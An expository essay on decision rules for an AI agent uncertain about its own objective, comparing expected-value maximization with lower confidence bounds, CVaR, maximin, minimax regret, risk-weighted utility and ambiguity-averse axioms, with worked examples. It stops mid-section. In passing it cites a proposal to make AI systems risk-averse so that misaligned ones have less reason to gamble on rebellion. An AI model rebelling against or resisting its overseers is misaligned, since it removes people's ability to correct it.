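# Should an agent be risk-averse about uncertainty over its own objective?

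## What it means to be unsure of one's objective

Researchers who build AI agents usually write an agent's goal as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is. The agent then looks for the behaviour with the highest total reward. This works well when somebody can write down the right function, as in chess, but for most tasks nobody can. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that people find it very hard to put exact numbers on their preferences, and that a full specification needs a number for every action in every situation. Much research therefore has the agent learn the reward function from people. The agent usually ends up with several candidate functions and a probability for each.

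An agent that assigns probabilities to candidate objectives can choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average reward, which is called expected-value maximization or risk neutrality. Alternatively, it can accept a lower average to avoid a low reward under a candidate that might be the true one. We call this caution objective-risk aversion.

### Where the probabilities come from

The agent learns by Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior, which is a probability for each candidate objective before any evidence comes in. It multiplies each prior probability by how likely the evidence would be if that candidate were true, then rescales the results to sum to one. These new probabilities are the posterior.

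The difficult part is the likelihood, because it requires a model of how people's behaviour depends on what they want. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer one model for many kinds of evidence. They treat everything a person does as a choice c from a set of options, made by someone who is roughly rational:

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

The sum runs over every option c′ the person could have chosen, and β measures how reliably the person picks better options. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at very high β the person almost never errs.

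Kinds of evidence differ mostly in the set of options the person chooses from. Someone comparing two robot trajectories chooses between those two, while someone demonstrating a task chooses from every trajectory they could have shown. Someone who presses an off switch chooses to stop the robot rather than let it continue. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) developed the idea that even a reward function written by hand can count as evidence about what its designer wanted.

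An agent might have two equally likely candidate objectives, one that rates trajectory 1 one unit better than trajectory 2 and one that rates it one unit worse. If a person picks trajectory 1 and the agent assumes β = 1, the probability of the first candidate rises from 0.50 to 0.73. A second comparison with the same result raises it to 0.88. If the agent had assumed β = 3, a single comparison would have raised it to 0.95. The agent's confidence depends heavily on β, an assumption about people that it may never have checked.

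More evidence doesn't always remove uncertainty about the objective. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) describe a four-state world where the expert's behaviour fits at least three kinds of reward function, each with its high reward in a different state. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) note that even with unlimited demonstrations, several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well.

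Language models are a harder case. Developers commonly train them against a reward model, a network fitted to people's comparisons of answers. The standard version outputs one score per answer, with no measure of how uncertain that score is, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. One remedy is to train several reward models and use their disagreement to estimate the spread of a posterior. The estimate is rough because models trained in similar ways can make the same mistakes.

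### A running example

Suppose an agent has narrowed its objective down to three candidates, A, B and C, and must choose between three options, Bold, Modest and Wait. Bold does very well if A is right and badly otherwise. Modest does fairly well under A and B and slightly badly under C. Wait changes nothing and scores zero under every candidate.

| Option | A (probability 0.80) | B (0.19) | C (0.01) | Mean | Standard deviation |
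|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | −6 | −6 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Modest | 4 | 2 | −1 | 3.57 | 0.91 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An expected-value maximizer picks Bold. It would make the same choice if it were certain of a single objective under which Bold had a value of 6.8, Modest 3.57 and Wait 0. The one-in-five chance that Bold is a mistake affects the decision only by lowering Bold's expected value.

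This holds far beyond the example. Ramachandran and Amir proved it for agents that act over many steps. Let π be a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. The total reward V that π earns is a weighted sum of the rewards R of the states it visits. The weights w(π) depend on how often the agent reaches each state and how soon, and the reward function has no influence on them. Therefore

E[V(π, R)] = E[w(π) · R]

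= w(π) · E[R]

The last line depends on the distribution over reward functions only through its mean, E[R]. Maximizing expected value under a posterior is therefore the same as treating the posterior mean as the true reward function, and two posteriors with equal means lead to the same policy however different their spreads. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an agent that plans this way discards the uncertainty they had worked to compute.

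The result applies only to an agent that chooses a policy using the evidence it already has. If the agent can ask a question first, the spread matters even to an expected-value maximizer. Suppose someone could tell the agent in the example which objective is true. It would then choose Bold under A, Modest under B and Wait under C. Its expected reward would be 8.38 instead of 6.8, so it should be willing to give up as much as 1.58 in reward for the answer.

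### Three attitudes that share a name

People use "risk aversion" for at least three different attitudes, and an argument for one of them isn't automatically an argument for another.

Objective-risk aversion concerns uncertainty about which reward function is the true one. An agent has this attitude if it prefers Modest to Bold in the table because Bold is bad under B and C.

Risk aversion in resources means treating each extra unit of money, compute or the like as worth less than the last. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, train language models towards one precise form of it, in which the utility of x dollars is

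u(x) = −exp(−0.01x)

For an agent with this utility, a coin flip for $100 is worth about as much as a certain $38, so it will take a certain $40 over the flip, even though the flip pays $50 on average. It will still take a 75% chance of $600 over a certain $5. This agent has no doubt about its objective, which is high expected u. Its caution comes from the shape of u. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) propose the trait for a different purpose, as a defence against AI systems whose goals are already wrong. A system that gains little from vast resources can be paid less to cooperate and has less reason to gamble on rebellion.

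The remaining attitude is aversion to chance in the world, such as dice, weather or a wheel that sometimes slips. A fourth option, Flip, scores 20 or 0 on a fair coin toss, whichever objective is true, so its average is 10 under A, B and C. An agent that is averse only to objective risk values Flip exactly as much as a certain 10, while an agent that dislikes chance itself would value it less.

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, show that the difference comes down to the order of two operations. Let U be a curve that flattens as reward R grows, and let m range over the models that the agent thinks possible. Then the agent maximizes one of these:

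Averse to chance in the world: the average over m of E[U(R) | m]

Averse to not knowing the right model: the average over m of U(E[R | m])

In the second line, the agent averages over chance outcomes within each model before applying the concave function, so it penalizes only disagreement between models. These models differ in how the world responds to actions, but chance and disagreement can be separated in the same way when the candidates differ only in reward.

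The two are easy to confuse in practice. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) optimizes the average of the worst cases of total return, and shows that the resulting agent is averse both to its ignorance of the model and to chance. Such an agent, averaging over its worst 20% of cases, would score Flip at 0, though no candidate objective gives it a reason to. An experiment with such an agent is therefore weak evidence about objective-risk aversion on its own.

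### Rules for a cautious agent

Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, place risk-averse rules between two older traditions, judging options only by their average outcome and judging them only by their worst. In the formulas below, X is the reward of an option, which varies because the true objective is uncertain. Most of the rules have a risk parameter, a number that sets how cautious the rule is.

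The lower confidence bound subtracts a penalty for spread:

LCB(X) = mean(X) − k · standard deviation(X)

Here k is the risk parameter, and k = 0 gives expected value. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) describes a rule of this kind for language models, which chooses among candidate answers by the lower confidence bound on each answer's reward. The usual method takes the answer with the highest estimated reward.

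Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average reward over the worst fraction α of cases. With α = 20% in the example, the worst fifth of Bold's cases are exactly B and C, so its CVaR is −6. For Modest the calculation is (0.19 × 2 − 0.01 × 1) / 0.20 = 1.85. The general formula, which also works when the cut falls in the middle of a candidate, is

CVaR(X) = max over σ of { σ − (1/α) · E[max(σ − X, 0)] }

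In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) apply this to a posterior over reward functions and let the user mix it with the mean in any proportion. (Their α runs the other way, so 0.95 means the worst 5%.) They average over chance in the world first, so their method is objective-risk aversion in the strict sense.

The worst-case rule, or maximin, chooses the option whose lowest reward under any candidate is highest:

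choose the option x that maximizes the minimum over r of r(x)

It uses probabilities only to decide which candidates are on the list, so candidate C, at 1%, counts as much as A, at 80%.

Minimax regret also needs no probabilities, but it measures something else. For each candidate, the agent asks how much worse an option does than the best option available under that candidate. The shortfall is the regret. It then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest:

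choose the option x that minimizes the maximum over r of { max over y of r(y) − r(x) }

Regan and Boutilier favour this rule because it penalizes an option only where some other option would have done better. It also guarantees that if the chosen policy's largest regret is δ, no other policy can do better by more than δ, whichever candidate objective is true.

| Rule | Bold | Modest | Wait | Choice |
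|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 6.8 | 3.57 | 0 | Bold |
| Lower confidence bound, k = 1 | 0.4 | 2.66 | 0 | Modest |
| CVaR, α = 20% | −6 | 1.85 | 0 | Modest |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 8 | 6 | 10 | Modest |
| Worst case | −6 | −1 | 0 | Wait |

Several of these rules are close relatives. Hahami and colleagues start from an imagined adversary who may shift probability towards the bad candidates but pays a price for every departure from the posterior. The reward that remains after the adversary's best move is

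−λ · log E[exp(−X/λ)]

where λ sets the price. (Economists know this as the multiplier criterion.) As λ grows the formula approaches the mean, and as λ shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case. If the posterior is a bell curve, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2λ, which is close in spirit to the lower confidence bound.

However, the bell-curve assumption can give badly wrong values. With λ = 1, the exact formula gives Bold a value of about −4.4, while the mean-minus-variance version gives −13.7, far below Bold's worst possible outcome. Unlike CVaR, penalties on spread can also rank an option below one that is never better, as Wang and Chapman point out for variance. For example, an option worth 10 under A and 0 under B and C is never worse than Wait, but its mean is 8 and its standard deviation is 4, so an agent using the lower confidence bound with k = 3 scores it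 at −4 and prefers to wait.

The worst-case agent's choice also depends on where zero lies under each candidate. Adding 7 to every payoff under B and C makes it switch from Wait to Modest. The same change doesn't affect an expected-value maximizer or an agent that minimizes regret, because all three options gain equally under each candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues met this problem in their planner and concluded that a cautious agent needs a reference point, for instance that staying put is worth zero under every candidate. The table follows that convention. But the scale of the payoffs can affect all three agents. If the payoffs under C were a thousand times larger, even an expected-value maximizer would choose Wait.

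### What could justify leaving the average?

Different ways of handling the same posterior can lead to different actions. Choosing Modest instead of Bold lowers expected reward by 3.23, nearly half of what was available. The standard axioms of rational choice also support maximizing expected value. Anyone who wants the agent to choose Modest or Wait therefore needs a reason, and the literature contains five main candidates.

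- Misspecification: the true objective may not be among the candidates at all, or the agent's model of how people reveal their wishes may be wrong.
- The Goodhart effect: an imperfect measure of value tends to become less reliable when an agent optimizes it, so the option that looks best may owe part of its score to error.
- Ambiguity aversion: it may be reasonable to prefer options whose probabilities are known to options whose probabilities are not, and nobody knows the odds on an objective as they know the odds on a coin.
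- Asymmetric stakes: a wrong guess can cost far more in some settings than in others, as in the contrast that Brown and colleagues draw between a car that meets a strange object on the road and a vacuum robot that meets a strange pattern on the floor.
- Corrigibility: an agent that is wary of its own best guess might be more willing to accept correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it.

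## The axiomatic case for maximizing expected value

An agent that picks Modest over Bold gives up 3.23 units of expected reward. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a simple argument against this choice, which is that a decision rule should consider every outcome an option might bring about and weigh each in proportion to its probability. The usual justification for weighing outcomes this way goes back to the 1940s, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms acts as if maximizing expected utility, a probability-weighted average of numbers attached to outcomes.

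### From four axioms to a weighted average

The axioms concern preferences between gambles. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, states them roughly as follows:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will swap Y for a gamble between X and Z when the chance of Z is small enough, and will keep Y when that chance is large enough.
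- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers "X with probability p, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability p, otherwise Z", whatever Z is.

The proof builds utilities from the agent's own choices. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees that the agent considers some gamble between the best and worst exactly as good as having that outcome for certain. The outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. Independence lets us replace an outcome with its equivalent gamble wherever it appears. For example, if an outcome called Fair has a utility of 0.9, a coin flip between Fair and the best outcome is as good as a gamble with a 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95 chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. Every gamble reduces in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, which is the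 gamble's expected utility.

Leonard Savage later removed the assumption that the agent starts with probabilities. His axioms concern acts whose results depend on the state of the world, and they yield both a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome. Savage replaced the independence axiom with the sure-thing principle, under which states where two acts give the same result should not affect the choice between them.

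People often violate this principle, as Maurice Allais showed in the 1950s. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Risk and Rationality*, a 2013 book by the philosopher Lara Buchak, gives this version:

| Chance | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | OK | OK | Bad | Bad |
| 10% | OK | Good | OK | Good |
| 1% | OK | Bad | OK | Bad |

Many people prefer L1 to L2, because L1 guarantees the OK outcome, but prefer L4 to L3. Yet L1 and L3 differ only in the 89% row, as do L2 and L4. No utilities fit both preferences, because the first requires that 0.11 × u(OK) exceed 0.10 × u(Good) + 0.01 × u(Bad), and the second requires the opposite.

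Cautious agents can also violate the sure-thing principle. Suppose the three rows are candidate objectives, and Bad, OK and Good are worth 0, 10 and 13. An agent that uses the lower confidence bound with k = 0.2 scores L1 at 10 and L2 at 9.93, but L3 at 0.47 and L4 at 0.52. It therefore prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, a combination the principle forbids.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* discusses another argument for expected utility, based on the long run. An agent that takes many independent gambles will probably end up close to the expected total. For example, a hundred rounds of Flip, which scores 20 or 0 on a fair coin, total about 1,000, give or take 100. But this argument is weak for uncertainty about objectives, because the true objective doesn't change between decisions. An agent that picks Bold a hundred times ends up with 1,000 if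 A is true and −600 if it isn't. These outcomes don't average out, so the case for risk neutrality about objectives has to rest on the axioms.

### Counting risk twice

A common objection to risk aversion is that it counts a dislike of gambling twice. Fair's utility of 0.9 was derived from the agent's willingness to gamble, so it already includes any such dislike. The objection applies to what EA Forum's *Risk aversion* calls "pure" risk aversion, which means turning down a gamble that offers more, on average, of what the agent actually values. It doesn't apply to risk aversion in resources, which expected utility allows for.

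The agent from the previous section values a coin flip for $100 at about $38 because its utility for money is curved. If a designer then adds a lower confidence bound computed on the utilities, the flip's value drops to about $17 with k = 0.5 and to zero with k = 1.

However, the charge of counting risk twice holds only if the rewards were measured with gambles. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) describes a system that does this by asking users whether they would rather have an outcome or a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Most learned reward functions come from comparisons instead. In the model of Jeon and colleagues, a large gap in reward between two trajectories means that a person reliably picks the better one, but it doesn't show which gambles the person would accept. A designer who makes such a reward function flatter at the top may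 therefore be correcting a measurement rather than counting risk twice.

### Sure losses

A more practical defence of the axioms is also available: an agent that violates them can lose for certain. Someone who starts with an apple and prefers bananas to apples, carrots to bananas and apples to carrots will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the apple again, three pennies poorer. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* applies this kind of argument to AI.

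The lower confidence bound is open to it too. Suppose the agent with k = 0.2 holds L2. It will pay 0.05 to swap L2 for L1, since it scores L2 at 9.93 and L1 at 10. It then learns whether the first candidate is the true objective. If it is, the agent gets OK, as it would have with L2, but has lost 0.05. If it isn't, the agent holds a certain OK and can swap it for a 10-in-11 chance of Good, with Bad otherwise. It scores that gamble at 11.07, so it pays another 0.05 to swap. But L2 would have left it with the same gamble. Whichever objective is true, the agent would have done better to keep L2.

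An agent that looks ahead can escape this trap, because it will foresee the second swap and refuse the first. Still, Bales accepts from the literature, mainly Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), that there are sure-loss arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence. Elliott Thornley disputes the argument for completeness in the case of AI. There is no sure-loss argument for continuity. The closest argument shows only that some agents would pay a penny to avoid a 1% risk, the same penny to avoid a 0.01% risk, and so on for ever smaller risks, which is strange but involves no guaranteed loss. The worst-case rule violates continuity in this way. In the running example, candidate C makes the agent choose Wait over Modest whether C's probability is 1% or one in a billion.

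Bales also doubts that sure-loss arguments tell us much about what advanced AI will be like. A sure loss matters only if someone knows the system's preferences, wants to exploit them and can offer the right trades. Fraudsters and hostile states mostly use lies, threats and better information, which work just as well on an agent that obeys every axiom. Avoiding all sure losses also takes effort that could go into other abilities, and exact expected-utility maximization is computationally intractable when an agent distinguishes enough states of the world. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclical preferences, yet they survive in highly competitive markets. Bales concludes that we should expect pressure towards expected-utility maximization, but no more than a rough approximation of it.

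That claim is about what AI systems will do, whereas a designer wants to know what to build, but much of it applies to both questions. If a cautious rule exposes an agent to sure losses only in trades that nobody is likely to offer, the drawback identified by the sure-loss argument could be small, and the designer may reasonably accept it in return for protection against a larger danger.

### Averaging over objectives

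The theorems give an agent one utility function, but our agent has several candidates. The natural extension is to compute an option's expected utility under each candidate, then average the results, weighting each by the candidate's probability. Boutilier (2003) calls this "expected expected utility" in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*.

One way to justify this treats an outcome and the true objective together as a single prize. If the agent's preferences among gambles over such prizes satisfy the axioms, the agent has a single utility function over the pairs. Suppose it also agrees with each candidate about gambles when that candidate is certain to be the true one. Two utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero point and their unit, as the representation theorems in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy state. So the agent's utility for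 outcome o under candidate r must have the form

a(r) · r(o) + b(r), with a(r) > 0

and the agent picks the option x with the highest value of

Σ P(r) · a(r) · E[r(x)]

The b terms drop out because they are the same for every option. The remaining expression allows no penalty on spread and no curve that flattens high rewards. It still contains the a terms, which are the units of the different candidates, and the axioms don't fix them. Boutilier warns that decisions made this way are sensitive to exactly how one represents the utility functions.

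The running example shows how sensitive. Multiplying every payoff under one candidate by the same positive number leaves that candidate's own preferences unchanged, yet it can change the agent's choice:

| Payoffs | Bold | Modest | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 6.8 | 3.57 | 0 | Bold |
| B multiplied by 4 | 3.38 | 4.71 | 0 | Modest |
| C multiplied by 100 | 0.86 | 2.58 | 0 | Modest |
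| C multiplied by 1,000 | −53.1 | −6.4 | 0 | Wait |

A risk-neutral agent can therefore make any of the three choices, depending on the units. Multiplying B's payoffs by 4 has the same effect on behaviour as raising B's probability from 19% to 48%. An observer who saw the agent pick Modest couldn't tell whether it was cautious, thought B was more probable, or thought more was at stake under B.

A designer could put all candidates on a common scale by setting the best option under each to 1 and the worst to 0. Boutilier's 2002 paper normalizes utilities to this range for convenience. A footnote says that the average makes sense only under certain "calibration assumptions" and suggests that uneasy readers think of utility as money. In the running example, the normalized averages are 0.80 for Bold, 0.52 for Modest and 0.15 for Wait, so Bold wins again. Adding a fourth option, Wreck, which scores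 −1,000 under A and zero under B and C, changes the result. Wreck stretches A's range so much that the difference between Bold and Modest under A almost disappears, and Modest wins by 0.99 to 0.80. An agent's choice between Bold and Modest shouldn't depend on an option it would never take.

The problem is worse when the candidates are very different. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) considers an agent that divides its belief between moral theories. If one theory counts in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", the second gets undue weight, and theories as different as utilitarianism and deontology may have no common scale at all. Candidates that describe one person's wishes are easier to compare. The β in Jeon and colleagues' model supplies a unit, because it ties differences in reward to how often the person errs. But if the person chooses carelessly about important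 things, those things will seem to hardly matter to them.

### The left square and the right square

Maximizing expected value can look reckless even when the candidate objectives are on a common scale. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, gives an example and defends the reckless-looking choice. A robot stands on the middle of three squares, and each turn it can step left, step right or stay. Under one candidate objective it earns 1 for every turn on the left square, and under the other it earns 1 for every turn on the right square. It assigns them probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, and it cannot learn more. To maximize expected value, it goes left and stays there forever, even though the probabilities differ by only 0.2 percentage points. Over 100 turns on the left square it can expect 50.1, but it gets nothing if the second objective is the true one.

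A fairer robot could spend 50 turns on the left, cross over, and spend the remaining 49 on the right. This is better than walking back and forth, which would waste half its turns in the middle and earn about 25 under either objective.

Now imagine someone who cares only about turns on the right square, and who must approve a rule for the robot before anyone knows which objective will get the higher probability. Each is equally likely to come out ahead. If the robot serves only the more probable objective, this person has an even chance of 100 turns, which is worth 50 on average. A robot that splits its time is worth 49 or 50, depending on which side it visits first, so about 49.5, and one that paces back and forth is worth 25. This person approves the extreme rule. Someone who cares only about the left square approves it for the same reason, and the two disagree only once they know who has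 lost. (They would be equally happy with a robot that always served the less probable objective, or one that picked a side at random. What they agree on in advance is that it should pick a side.)

The difference in average reward is small, and the option that averages 50 yields either 100 or nothing, so anyone even mildly risk-averse would take the split. Armstrong's conclusion holds only if the reward numbers already include any such risk aversion. The double-counting charge rests on the same assumption.

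The example also leaves out learning. Rohin Shah points out in a comment on Armstrong's post, and Armstrong agrees, that an agent that can gather information about the true reward will almost always do worse if it simply optimizes the most likely or the expected reward. If the robot could spend one turn finding out which objective is right, it would earn 99 instead of an expected 50.1.

### When the verdict fails

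Armstrong lists four conditions under which we shouldn't unduly fear the extreme policy. The agent must average over the candidate objectives rather than pursue only the most likely one. The ideal objective must be among the candidates, and its probability must not be unfairly penalized. The rewards must be on a common scale, and they must already include any diminishing returns.

The averaging condition matters when a compromise is available. Suppose another square gives a reward of 0.7 a turn under the left objective and 0.5 under the right one. Its average reward is 0.60, against 0.501 for the left square, so a robot that averages goes there even if it isn't averse to risk. A robot that pursued only the most likely objective would stay on the left square. Averaging doesn't always lead to compromise, though. If the other square instead gives 1.5 under the left objective and −0.1 under the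 right one, its average is 0.70, and the robot goes there even though its reward is negative if the right objective is true.

A more serious problem arises when the agent gives the ideal objective too little probability. Learning methods tend to favour simple hypotheses, and what people want is probably not simple. If so, the person who cares about the ideal objective no longer has an even chance of being on the winning side, and would be foolish to approve the extreme rule. Armstrong would prefer to improve the model so that it gives the ideal objective more probability. The second-best remedy is to force the agent to be fairer between candidates, which is a form of caution. I suspect this will often be the only remedy available, because the designer won't know how much probability to restore to the ideal objective.

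If the ideal objective is not among the listed candidates, caution about those candidates may not help either. An option that scores well under every candidate passes all the rules in the previous section, including the worst-case rule, even if it destroys something that no candidate mentions. A later post by Armstrong, *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, gives the example of an AI whose target refers only to world GDP and human survival. No function of those two variables will make it care about happiness. The agent needs either more candidates or a kind of caution that doesn't depend on the list, such as staying close to what people already do.

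An objective can also lose out because it is hard to satisfy. If a turn on the right square earned only 0.5, the robot would go left even with a 60% probability on the right-square objective, because 0.4 × 1 is more than 0.6 × 0.5. With many candidate objectives, the agent puts its effort into those that are easy to satisfy and not too improbable. Armstrong proposes rescaling the rewards but concedes that every standard method of doing so introduces its own distortions. This is a modelling problem, and the case of Wreck shows one way rescaling can go wrong.

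The remaining condition concerns diminishing returns. Armstrong changes the example so that after n turns on a square, the next turn there earns 1/(log(n) + 1). This reward declines very slowly, but after 1,000 turns on the left square, another turn there earns only about 0.13. Even if the robot assigns 80% probability to the left objective, that turn has an expected value of 0.10, compared with nearly 0.20 for a turn on a barely visited right square. Armstrong finds that as long as both objectives have some probability and the robot discounts the future, the best policy visits both squares infinitely often. The robot now looks cautious, but it is still maximizing expected value. Its behavior improved because the reward function is more accurate, though designers may find it hard to know how quickly returns diminish for the things people care about.

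In the later post, Armstrong turns this into a general argument. Someone with a good reason to use a worst-case rule can build that reason into the candidate objectives and their probabilities, then weigh it against everything else, which the worst-case rule itself can't do. Suppose that only one variable out of a trillion trillion is essential, and the agent doesn't know which. A worst-case agent protects every variable as if it were essential. If one has already gone negative, the agent will sacrifice almost any amount of other value for a tiny chance of repairing it.

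Armstrong calls the argument "not fully proven" and concedes that in practice a worst-case rule might be safer if people are bad at writing down all their trade-offs. I think that exception applies in many cases. The argument is strong when the designer can describe the danger, and so include it in the model, but much weaker when the reason for caution is that the model has probably left something out.

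### Buchak's defence of risk aversion

Buchak rejects the independence axiom. Ahmed's *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* explains that Buchak agrees that maximizing expected utility is enough for rational preference but denies that rationality requires it. Buchak disputes what the book calls global neutrality. For an expected-utility maximizer, raising Bold's payoff under B by one unit always adds 0.19 to Bold's value, whether B is Bold's worst case or its best. Buchak thinks a rational person may care more about the worst case.

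The alternative is risk-weighted expected utility. List an option's possible payoffs from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting at least xᵢ. Then

REU = x₁ + g(P₂) · (x₂ − x₁) + … + g(Pₙ) · (xₙ − xₙ₋₁)

The agent starts from the worst payoff and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function g of the probability of getting at least that much. If g(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility, as *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) points out. If g(p) = p², improvements that aren't certain count for less. Bold then scores 4.24 and Modest 3.22, so the agent still picks Bold. With g(p) = p³, the agent switches to Modest, which scores 2.93 to Bold's 2.19. Setting g(p) = p² also produces the common preferences in Allais's example, since L1 scores higher than L2 (10 to 9.83) and L4 higher than L3 (0.130 to 0.121).

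Defenders of expected utility usually reply by redescribing the outcomes. Someone who turns down a certain OK and ends up with Bad also has a reason for regret. This makes the outcome worse than Bad in L4, where nothing was certain, and once the utilities differ, the preferences no longer violate independence. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists this among three possible responses to Allais, along with calling the preferences irrational and giving up expected utility, as Buchak does. Bales notes, however, that with enough freedom to redescribe outcomes, one can call any behaviour expected-utility maximization. Even a person who pays three pennies to get an apple back might value a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two.

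Under Buchak's theory with g(p) = p², one round of Flip scores 5, but two rounds judged together score 12.5, more than twice as much, because good luck on one coin toss can offset bad luck on the other. Two rounds of Bold score exactly twice as much as one, because the same objective is true both times. So if an agent that is unsure of its objective judges its decisions together, repetition reduces its caution about chance but not about its objective.

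But the theory permits risk aversion without requiring it. It also doesn't determine which g an agent should use when it acts for other people, whose attitudes to risk may differ from one another's and from the designer's. And it takes the agent's probabilities as given, so it doesn't help an agent whose posterior might be wrong.

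## Axioms that allow for ambiguity and misspecified models

An agent that learns what people want can rarely be sure of its probabilities, because they depend on a prior and an assumed β. Economists have worked out axioms for agents that don't trust a single set of probabilities, and some of these axioms also cover agents that suspect all their models are wrong.

### Ellsberg's urn and the maxmin rule

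The subject began with *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961), which described situations in which many reasonable people don't want to follow Savage's axioms. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) sets out the best-known one. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and each bet pays $100 or nothing.

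| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People typically prefer Red to Black, and Black-or-yellow to Red-or-yellow. No probabilities fit both choices, because one implies that red is more probable than black and the other implies the reverse. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, since the yellow column is the same within each pair. Both preferred bets have a known chance of winning, so the pattern shows ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg thought that people who choose this way act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, though they don't actually expect the worst.

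In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler found axioms that permit these choices. They weakened the independence axiom, under which mixing each of two options with the same third option never changes which one the agent prefers. The urn shows why this is too strong, because mixing can work as a hedge. A bet on black and a bet on yellow each have an unknown chance of winning, but choosing between them by coin flip gives a chance of exactly 1/3, because the black and yellow balls always add up to 60.

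Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when the third option is constant, meaning that it has the same value in every state of the world and so can't hedge anything. This weaker axiom is called certainty-independence. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between two options, it finds a mixture of them at least as good. Together with standard axioms such as transitivity and continuity, these hold exactly when the agent has a utility function u and a set C of probability distributions, and ranks each option f by

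V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

This is the maxmin rule. It produces the usual choices in the urn example even if C is quite small. If the agent thinks there are between 25 and 35 black balls, then in the worst case Black has 25 winning balls, against 30 for Red, and Red-or-yellow has 55, against 60 for Black-or-yellow.

Maxmin evaluates each action under the worst probabilities for it, whereas the worst-case rule uses the worst candidate objective. Suppose the agent in the running example is sure that C has a probability of 1%, but thinks that A's could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. Bold's average reward then ranges from 2.0 to 8.4 and Modest's from 2.97 to 3.77, so the agent picks Modest because its minimum is higher. If the lower bound on A's probability were 0.6 or more, the agent would pick Bold. If the agent allowed for every possible distribution, the two rules would coincide and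 it would wait.

### Separating belief from caution

Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, note that a large set C can mean that the agent has little information, that it strongly dislikes ambiguity, or both. This is awkward for a designer, who can make a maxmin agent less cautious only by changing what it treats as possible.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2003), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, separate the two. Their agent has a belief μ about which probability distribution π is the right one. It ranks options by

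V(f) = E_μ[ φ( E_π[u(f)] ) ]

This rule has the same form as Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's rule for an agent that dislikes not knowing which model is right. If φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If φ flattens as its input grows, the agent is ambiguity-averse, and as φ curves more sharply, the rule approaches maxmin.

Suppose A's probability in the running example is either 0.5 or 0.9, and the agent thinks these equally likely. Let φ(x) = −exp(−αx). At α = 0.1, Bold is as good as a guaranteed 4.7 and Modest as good as a guaranteed 3.4. At α = 1, the values are 2.7 and 3.3, so the agent switches to Modest even though its beliefs are the same.

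### An agent unsure of its own utility function

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, study a problem closer to that of an uncertain objective. Their agent knows the probabilities but has a set W of possible utility functions for money. For each function v, it works out a lottery's certainty equivalent, the sum of money exactly as good as the lottery, and it uses the lowest:

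V(p) = lowest value over v in W of v⁻¹(E_p[v])

For example, the agent might think that an even chance of $10,000 or nothing is worth somewhere between $3,500 and $4,500 to it. It will then pay at most $3,500.

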